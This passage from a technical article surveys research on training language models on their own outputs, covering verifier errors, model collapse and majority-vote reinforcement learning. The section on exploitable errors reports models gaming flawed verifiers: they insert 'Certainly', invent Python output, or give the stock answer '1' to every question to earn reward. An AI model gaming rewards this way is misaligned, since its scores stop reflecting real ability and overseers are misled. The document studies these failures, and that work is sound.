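| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.1% → 5.6% | 37.0% → 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.4% → 13.6% | 55.9% → 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1% → 20.2% | 74.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 30.7% | 85.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% → 43.8% | 97.9% → 96.7% |

The smallest model gained nothing on the word problems but nearly doubled its score on the exercises, while the largest gained on the word problems and scored slightly lower on the exercises. Whether a model is good enough to improve by training on its own output therefore depends as much on the problems as on the model. The two losses on GSM8K, about four and six questions out of 1,319, are too small to be evidence of harm, but they show that three rounds brought these models no lasting gain.

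A separate test on GSM8K changed only the number of problems per round. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5% each time. With 2,400 problems per round it reached 30.7%, with 1,200 it reached 28.1%, and with 600 it fell to 23.5%. At the starting success rate, the first round yields about 165 correct answers from 600 problems and about 660 from 2,400. Whether the model improved thus depended on how many of its own correct answers it had to learn from.

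In the run with 600 problems, however, accuracy dropped to 21.6% in the first round and then rose slightly in each of the next two, so the decline did not keep building. The first round of training on a small set of correct answers seems to have damaged the model, and the later rounds seem to have slowly repaired it.

More attempts at each problem also helped. When the researchers allowed up to 16 attempts and kept the first correct one, Qwen3-8B gained 5.3 points instead of 3.2 from 2,400 problems. Extra attempts produce more training examples and also make them more representative, because a single attempt mostly solves problems that are easy for the model.

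To control difficulty more finely, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a small network. They chose problem sets on which its starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy tended to fall on the easiest sets. On the hardest, it became unstable, and in some runs the model could no longer solve any problems with a particular route length. Where accuracy improved, most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and it levelled off clearly below 100%.

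### Easy problems first

If a model is too weak for the problems that matter, a developer can start it on easier ones. In the simplified version with A = 0.3, suppose a model solves 20% of some easy problems and 10% of some medium ones. Because 10% is below the lower fixed point of 11.5%, training on the medium problems alone is not guaranteed to improve the model. One round of training on the easy problems guarantees that it will solve at least 33% of them. If it is still half as successful on the medium problems, it now solves about 16% of those, and a round of training on them guarantees at least 26%.

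The steps in difficulty must not be too large. In the same example, if the model were only a quarter as successful on the medium problems, the round of easy practice would raise its success rate on them to about 8%, still below the lower point. If the two sets were almost equally hard, the order would hardly matter.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of difficulty levels. They compare a curriculum that moves up one level each round with training on an even mixture of all levels in every round, using the same number of problems. The curriculum has the better guarantee under certain conditions on the starting success rate, the number of problems and the spacing of the levels. For a given uncertainty about the spacing, moderate steps between levels need the fewest problems. As the number of available problems falls towards a critical value, the range of starting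 models for which the curriculum is provably better collapses.

In the shortest-route task, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when the model's success rate was 15% to 41% higher, in relative terms, on the first level than on the second. For models that started with success rates between 35% and 55%, the advantage usually first appeared at 2,000 to 3,000 problems per round.

The researchers then tried curricula of varying strictness on ten types of exercise from DeepMind Mathematics, already sorted into easy, medium and hard. In the strictest version, each round used problems from one level only. In the looser versions, each round also included some from the other two. A looser version gave the best result for nine of the ten types. For one type of addition and subtraction, it beat the even mixture by 17 percentage points. The strictest version did worse than the even mixture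 for four types.

These results support the case for moderate steps, though less strongly than the count of nine in ten suggests. Several of the best gains were under one point and about as large as their standard errors. Liu and colleagues had also left out types of exercise where the order of problems made little difference or the three levels were too similar in difficulty.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a stronger result about easy problems. It analyses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer. If the training problems include enough simple ones, the network learns an efficient step-by-step method that works on problems of any complexity. Without them, learning becomes intractable, which matches what Prakash and Buvanesh saw in their path-finding task.

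## What happens when the filter makes mistakes

The theories in the previous section assume a verifier that never makes mistakes, but most verifiers do. The simplest case to analyze is a training loop with no filter.

### Training on everything

If a developer keeps every output, TPR and FPR are both 1 and J is 0. The training data is then as accurate as the model that wrote it, apart from random variation, so training on it doesn't systematically raise accuracy. The random variation does damage the model, however.

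If a model produces a certain output once in 1,000 attempts and the next model trains on 1,000 samples, those samples will miss that output about 37% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in its data will then never produce it, and later rounds can't bring it back. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model keeps losing outputs until only one remains. Each output's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. If the correct answer to a problem starts at 20%, the model has a one in five chance of ending up always right on that problem, and otherwise ends up always wrong. Average accuracy over many such problems is still 20%, but the model now gives only one answer to each.

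When each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous one, the models can degrade in a process that Shumailov and colleagues call model collapse. In early collapse the model loses rare outputs, and in late collapse its outputs vary little and no longer resemble the original data. The researchers tested this with Wikipedia text on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text gave a perplexity of 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

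Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the main problem was discarding the original data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. In some series, each model's output replaced the previous training data, and prediction error rose from one generation to the next. In others, they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, and error stayed level or fell. Extra data alone doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, only more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with ever larger amounts of synthetic text. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that error in simple linear models keeps growing when new data replaces the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to prove that error in these models stays below a fixed limit when the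 data accumulates.

Keeping the original data limits the harm but doesn't improve the model. It only slowed the decline of an image model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on a mix of real and generated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

These were all small models, and reports of successful self-training usually involve larger ones. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether size explained the difference in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each generate a billion tokens of general text, trained each model further on its own text, and repeated this for three rounds. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how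 much real text they supplied as a prompt. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

The training procedure was not at fault, since training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the scores, but they did find a difference in quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the original text to the smaller model's unprompted writing in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. The researchers also tried filtering the text by the model's own perplexity, keeping the third that the model found most predictable, the middle third or the least predictable third, but no version beat the starting model.

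Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful loops come from what people build into them, such as well-chosen prompts and filters. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it didn't test a filter that worked. The losses were also small, one or two points over three rounds.

### How a filter changes the odds

If a share a of the outputs is correct, a filter keeps a × TPR correct outputs and (1 − a) × FPR incorrect ones. Dividing one by the other gives

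odds of a correct output after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR / FPR

where the odds are the number of correct outputs for each incorrect one. At 10% accuracy they are 1 to 9. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct outputs and 50% of incorrect ones multiplies the odds by 1.4, so 13.5% of the kept outputs are correct. If training makes the model reproduce that proportion, the next round takes it to 17.9%, and it passes 50% in the seventh round. With the two rates swapped, accuracy falls to 7.4% after one round and 5.4% after two.

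Whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether J is positive or negative. The base model's accuracy affects how many rounds it takes to improve. With the same verifier, a model that starts at 1% accuracy needs 14 rounds to pass 50%.

The speed of improvement depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which J does not measure. The verifier above has a J of 0.2, as does one that accepts 21% of correct outputs and 1% of incorrect ones, but the stricter verifier raises accuracy from 10% to 70% in a single round. It also keeps only 3% of the attempts, while the verifier above keeps 52%. A strict filter therefore needs many more attempts, because a round with too few correct answers can make a model worse, as Liu and colleagues found on GSM8K.

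### Reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier

GRPO adjusts the model by comparing scores within a group, so the odds rule doesn't describe it exactly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a faulty verifier does to it. If the verifier accepts a share q of all attempts, GRPO gives each accepted attempt a score of (1 − q)/σ and each rejected one −q/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct attempts then score (TPR − q)/σ on average, and wrong attempts score (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ, which leads to the equation

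dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- w is the probability that an attempt at a given problem is wrong, and dw/dt is the rate at which it changes during training.
- η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.
- J is TPR minus FPR.
- σ is √(q(1 − q)), and q, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, is TPR − J × w.
- w²(1 − w)² is largest when half the attempts are wrong, and zero when all or none are.

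Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether errors shrink or grow. If J is above 0, errors shrink towards zero. If J is 0, the model drifts without any steady trend, and if J is below 0, errors grow until every attempt is wrong. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends.

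The equation also contains the zero-reward barrier, since w does not change when it is exactly 1. Progress is very slow just short of the barrier. Even with a perfect verifier, the model improves less than a hundredth as fast on a problem it solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained to write Python programs. They used a test suite to check whether each program was correct, then changed some of the verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They trained on about 10,000 problems for two passes, with eight attempts per problem and five runs per setting. The base model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

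| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The table shows a clear reversal at J = 0. It also shows that accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J, as the equation predicts for a weak model. At the base model's accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the verifier that rejects most correct programs and 0.7 for the one that accepts most wrong ones, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the stricter verifier.

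The size of the fall at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. J/σ is about −0.2 there, so accuracy should have fallen less than a third as fast as it rose in the slower of the two runs at J = 0.3. That run gained less than two points, yet the runs at J = −0.1 lost almost all their accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer programs, which exceed the length limit and earn no reward even when they are correct. That would lower J as training goes on, and would mean the error rates changed even though the experiment was designed to keep them fixed.

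Two passes are also too few to show that a noisy run eventually catches up with a clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. In their theory, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in *Tulu 3*, prevents the noisy run from catching up. The model's accuracy then settles between its starting value and 100% when J is positive, and between its starting value and zero when J is negative. The sharp change at J = 0 becomes gradual, and a noisier verifier leaves the model permanently less accurate.

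### Errors in real verifiers

The equation assumes that errors are independent and that the chance of one depends only on whether the answer is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that these assumptions rarely hold.

Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because they don't treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. In work by Cai and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones (J of about 0.9). A language model checking the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of correct ones and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J of about 0.5). Test suites tend to accept wrong programs because they leave some cases untested. Rajan (2026) sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified,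 a benchmark of software repairs, and found that 28.5% of them had tests that passed a repair known to be wrong.

A filter's errors also cluster in particular tasks. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) used a language model to judge four attempts at each of 20 airline customer-service tasks, and compared its verdicts with those of a trusted program. The judge accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes, so J was about 0.7. But it was wrong on every attempt at three tasks and right on every attempt at the other 17, so the average J describes neither group.

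The rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues, who tested a verifier that works without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It then accepted 83% of wrong answers, so J would be positive only if it accepted more than 83% of correct ones. These measurements compare different models, and Gupta and Joshi caution that evidence for the same drift within a single training run is still limited. If the drift does happen there, a verifier that is good enough for the base model may not be good enough for the model that the loop produces.

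A verifier can also stop working without any visible sign. Wang and Qi examined a check on their company's platform, which automatically repairs deployed AI agents. Before the platform trains a model on a set of agent records, a language model scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and a low score blocks the training. The scoring model was instructed to reward a wide range of tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few.

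In the setting the company used, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. It returned the same score when the researchers deleted every mention of balance from the instructions. In nine of the 37 configurations, the score stayed the same at all four levels of imbalance, and none reported an error. All nine used the smallest of the three judge models. That model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, but on identical inputs the two larger judges' scores did change with the imbalance.

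This gate scored whole data sets, so it has no true or false positive rate for single answers. The equivalent fault in an answer checker would be a J of 0. Wang and Qi recommend two quick tests. One removes the property the verifier is supposed to measure and checks whether the score changes. The other confirms that the settings the verifier relies on took effect. Rewriting the instruction as an explicit limit also worked. The judge followed a rule that no data set could score above 0.10 if one task made up more than half of it.

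### Errors that training can exploit

Random errors often do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. Tolerance varies between models, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, even though the equation predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4.

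Errors that depend on what the model writes can be far worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built flaws into an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

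With the first flaw, the model began its answers with "Certainly!" but still got most of the sums right. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the attempts in each group no longer differed in reward, and learning stopped. With the second flaw, the model wrote Python and made up the output, because it could not run the code. Since this was rewarded, it replaced the ordinary working that had produced correct answers.

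J does not predict this collapse. The flawed verifier accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could not fall below 0. J started close to 1 because few answers contained the word "Python". According to the equation, accuracy should have risen or, at worst, stayed the same. The equation fails because it treats all wrong answers alike. If a model's ordinary working is right half the time, it is rewarded half the time, while an answer containing "Python" is rewarded every time. Writing "Python" in every answer is also much easier to learn than getting every sum right.

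The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer. A verifier that accepted more near misses on one side than the other could cause collapse, even though it made fewer errors. Rejecting correct answers of a particular kind did less harm, because the model could learn to avoid that kind. For example, when the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, the model switched to Chinese.

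In these experiments, a flaw in the verifier did more damage when the base model already used the trigger word more often and when the word brought more extra reward. Gupta and Joshi add that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. So a more capable base model, which gets past the zero-reward barrier more easily, may also find more of the verifier's weaknesses.

Accuracy has also risen when J was 0. Rulin Shao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi discuss, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthened habits the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each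 MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a rising score is weak evidence that a verifier works.

### Filtering as a remedy for collapse

If unfiltered training leads to collapse, a filter may prevent it, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter must be. In their theory, a model labels items as belonging to one of two classes, a verifier discards some of the labels, and a new classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfect if the first model's error rate is below

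w* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and gets everything wrong if the error rate is above it. This amounts to saying that more than half of the kept labels must be right.

That is a stricter condition than a positive J. For the verifier that accepts 70% of correct and 50% of incorrect outputs, w* is 58%. A model with 10% accuracy has an error rate of 90%, so it would fail under this theorem but improve every round under the odds rule. The results differ because the new model copies the proportions in its data under the odds rule, whereas in Feng and colleagues' theory it adopts whichever label is more common, so a wrong majority becomes unanimous. Under their theory, a weaker base model needs a more selective verifier. The verifier must accept correct labels at more than four times the rate of incorrect ones if the model's accuracy is 20%, and at more than nine times the rate if it is 10%.

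Few real tasks have only two possible answers, and when wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, the correct one can stand out without being in the majority. Feng and colleagues used a task with many possible answers in their main experiment. They trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true one. When the network gave a single answer to each problem, it was right 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was correct for 60.4% of the problems, but the network could not pick out the correct ones, and choosing between the 50 by its own probabilities gave an accuracy of only 19.2%.

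The researchers then trained new networks on up to 10 million of these answers, 50 times as many as the original network had seen. The new networks did worse than the original when the answers were unfiltered, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect filter. The researchers also tried filters that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones, and the new networks began to beat the original when w* reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues regard this as close to their theorem, but the original network's error rate was about 80%, so the theorem would put the turning point at 0.8. The task therefore needed a considerably weaker filter than the theorem predicts. At 0.65 the filter lets through about half of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the kept answers are correct.

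A more capable model is not necessarily a better filter. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then used Llama-2 and Llama-3 separately to select some of them for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were no better than random ones, while Llama-2's selections helped.

Feng and colleagues studied one round of filtering. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed many rounds for a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. Their verifier accepts data points that lie close enough to its own line, which may differ slightly from the true one. The first rounds help because the filter removes random error. Over many rounds, the fitted line moves to the verifier's line, and if that is not the true one, the gains stop or reverse. A stricter filter changes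 how quickly the fitted line moves there, but not where it ends up. A consistent bias in the filter therefore determines the final result, whereas the noise in Rad and colleagues' theory only slows learning.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. With an outside verifier, its digits became clear and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, but without one they degraded badly.

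Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared filters on the language model Qwen3-4B-Thinking over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and Zhang trained it on those that passed the filter. The strictest filter required the right answer, recalculated the arithmetic, checked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and rejected impossible quantities, such as a negative number of people. Zhang used MATH-500 to test whether the gains carried over to harder problems.

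| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One at random per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| All that match the model's majority answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| All with the right answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and all checks passed | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Without a filter, both scores rose slightly in the first round and fell in every later round. The solutions also grew more alike, as the theory of collapse predicts. When the answer key was the only filter, accuracy peaked in the second or third round and then slipped. Only the strictest filter brought gains in all five rounds. In the first round it rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers, which Zhang describes as lucky guesses. An answer key can therefore have a J near 1 for identifying right answers but a lower J for identifying sound reasoning.

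In the first round, the unfiltered model trained on 7,473 solutions and the one with the answer key on 46,836, so some of the difference between them may come from the amount of data. The strictest filter kept fewer solutions than the answer key alone, 30,983, so the amount of data can't explain its lead. The length of the solutions might explain part of it. The test allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, and the training solutions had a limit of 1,536. Solutions that reached an answer and passed every check may have been shorter than the rest, in which case the model was partly learning to finish within the limit.

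## Majority vote as the source of the training signal

Answer keys exist only for problems someone has already solved. For other problems, the model can attempt each one many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In Zhang's comparison of filters on GSM8K, filtering by majority vote worked almost as well as filtering by the answer key. But the votes come from the model being trained, so majority vote shares the model's mistakes and changes during training.

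### From one round of voting to a continuous loop

In 2022, Huang and colleagues at Google applied this idea to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled many solutions to each question and fine-tuned the model on those that ended in the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that work of this kind usually stopped after one or a few rounds.

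In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which repeats the vote as the model trains. The model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers. In the usual setup, it makes 64 attempts at a question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. The model then trains on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 otherwise. When the question comes up again, the program takes a new vote from the updated model's attempts.

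*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives TTRL results for five small models, all of which improved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition questions. Without any training, a vote among 16 attempts scored 65.0% on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME. TTRL therefore gained less than voting on AIME, though the trained model needs only one attempt per question.

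Some of the gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Qwen3-4B rose from 0.0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 2,560 tokens per answer. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,240 tokens and turned on its long reasoning mode. It scored 38.9% on AIME 2025 before any training, so the score of zero reflects the token limit more than the model's ability.

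### The correct answer needs only a narrow lead

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 25%. The other 45% are scattered over many rare wrong answers. With enough votes, the correct answer wins. If the 30% and 25% were swapped, that wrong answer would win instead.

| | Correct 30%, leading wrong answer 25% | Correct 25%, leading wrong answer 30% |
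|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts rewarded (TPR) | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong attempts rewarded (FPR) | 0% | 30/75 = 40% |
| J | 1 | −0.4 |

Majority vote picks the correct answer when that answer is more common than any single wrong one, so the success rate a model needs varies by question. A rate of 10% is enough if no wrong answer reaches 10%, while 45% is too low if a single wrong answer has 46%. Near the threshold, a shift of five percentage points can turn majority vote from a perfect verifier into one that favours errors. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold of 50%, but they assume only two possible answers, as in a yes/no question.

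A majority vote can go wrong in two ways. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the vote may include too few attempts to identify the most common answer. More attempts reduce only the second kind of error. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the main rival answer 25% of the time, the correct answer beats its rival in about 70% of votes with 64 attempts and about 98% with 1,000. If those percentages are swapped, the same increase in attempts lowers the correct answer's chance of beating its rival from about 30% to about 2%.

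In the exchanged case with 64 attempts, J initially averages about 0.02, because it is 1 in the 30% of votes that the correct answer wins and −0.4 in the rest. The success rate would hold roughly steady at first, while the leading wrong answer became more common and the scattered ones less common. Later the leading wrong answer would win almost every vote, and the success rate would fall.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where this leads. If p is the current share of the majority answer, and training optimises fully against that label, then

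new odds = p / (1 − p) × e^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model that cast the votes. Real updates go only part of the way. But if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the majority was right at the start.

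Wang and colleagues tested TTRL with five models on AIME 2024 and on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. In their results, a model's average accuracy was a poor guide to whether training would improve the model or make it worse.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.9% → 3.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
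| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.4% → 13.3% | 43.5% → collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.9% → 16.7% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1% → 19.1% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.2% → 20.0% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

No model lost accuracy on AIME, not even one that started at 3%, while a model that started at 54% on the multiple-choice questions got worse. One likely reason is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can be spread over many values. With ten options or fewer, a single wrong answer can more easily get the most votes. Four of the five final AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30 (one, four, five and six), as one would expect if the model now gives the same answer to a question every time.

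### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of problems. When trained on MATH or older AIME questions, the model did about as well on separate test questions as one trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it did about as well at first and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed as its reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in a similar collapse.

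In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers in such a run, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems. The accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2. By the last 50 steps, nearly every answer was "1", which is correct for about 2.4% of the problems. On one algebra question, a model trained by majority vote correctly worked out that the result was −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

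Wrong majorities on individual questions don't fully explain this, because the model also abandoned answers that it had been getting right. Ye and colleagues point out that the model uses the same parameters for every question, so when "1" wins the vote on some questions, training makes "1" slightly more probable on all questions, and it wins more votes. Giving the same answer to every question earns the full reward and is easier than solving the problems. Once all the attempts agree, learning stops, so the model doesn't recover.

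Rewards based on the model's confidence have similar problems. They use the probabilities the model gives its own tokens, so they need neither an answer key nor a vote. He et al. compared four of them with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and accuracy rose and then fell with all five. One multiplies the token probabilities. Each extra token lowers the product, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others reward low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself. Accuracy fell more slowly with majority voting and with the fourth reward, self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from an even spread.

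He et al. varied four training settings to try to prevent the fall. Some settings delayed it considerably, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A stronger base model also helps but does not solve the problem. When Ye et al. tested Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1% over ten passes.

He et al. found no collapse within 600 steps when training on 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more did collapse. Shafayat et al. suggest that, with few questions, the model soon settles on a separate answer to each and stops learning before it can start giving the same answer to every question.

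### Errors on one problem, gains on another

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

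The researchers then trained the model separately on each of six problems where the attempt with the highest reward was usually wrong. Each time, the model began to correctly answer two other problems it had been getting wrong. Both had also improved in the first experiment, so the model's confidence already tended to favour their correct answers. Training on an unrelated error made the model more decisive in general, which helped on questions where it already favoured the correct answer. Because the two problems were hand-picked, they don't show how common this effect is.

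A larger test used majority voting to label 32 training problems, chosen because the most common of 64 answers was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model's scores still improved on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. Its attempts agreed more and more until they were nearly unanimous, while its accuracy fell to zero. This seems to contradict He and colleagues' result, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training questions, where reinforcing wrong answers directly lowers it, while He and colleagues measured it on other questions. The drop was also small, since the model began at 0.8%, or about eight correct attempts out of 960.

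### An early sign of trainability

He et al. propose testing a base model by training it briefly on majority vote and measuring how soon it collapses. They define the model collapse step as the step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the vote's rewards and the true ones, drops below 1%. In seven models from three families, it ranged from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the collapse step predicted those gains better than pass@k did. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models with the key.

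Seven models are a small sample. He et al. also say that the test can be run without knowing the true answers, but reward accuracy as they define it can't be calculated without them. A developer with no labels would need a substitute, such as watching for a sudden jump in agreement.

A model's size is a poor guide to how long it can train before failing. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, with less than a fifth of the parameters, did not fail until about step 200. A version of the Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples from a stronger model kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

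### Which remedies lower the bar

A few true labels can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and found that accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on other tests. Stopping there preserves the gains, but it doesn't help a model whose majority answers are wrong from the start.

Taking all the labels from the base model before training and never updating them made training stable, with gains similar to those from fresh votes. A stock answer no longer earns the full reward, because the labels differ from question to question. But the labels still include the base model's wrong majority answers, so the competence required is the same. Training on only the third of problems with the strongest agreement also prevented collapse for three passes. This avoids the questions that are too hard for the model.

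Ye and colleagues remove the incentive for a stock answer in another way. Their method still rewards answers according to how common they are, but applies the training signal only to the reasoning and formatting around the answer tokens. Qwen3-14B-Base then peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%. A smaller model stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual signal, but collapsed quickly when they received three-quarters.

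Masking also let weaker base models train without the late collapse that majority voting caused. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts had all failed, and the model eventually solved about 65% of them at least once. That figure is cumulative, so some of the rise comes from making more attempts. Masking lowers the competence a model needs for stable training, but it doesn't change the threshold on each question. If most attempts reach the same wrong answer, training still reinforces the reasoning that led there.

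Yan and colleagues withhold the reward unless the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. Both worked cases above would fail this test, so the method would reward neither the correct answer nor the wrong one. Weak majorities are especially risky in GRPO because it gives each rewarded attempt a higher score when fewer attempts earn the reward. A rewarded attempt scores about 1.5 if 30% of its group earns the reward, but only 0.5 if 80% does.

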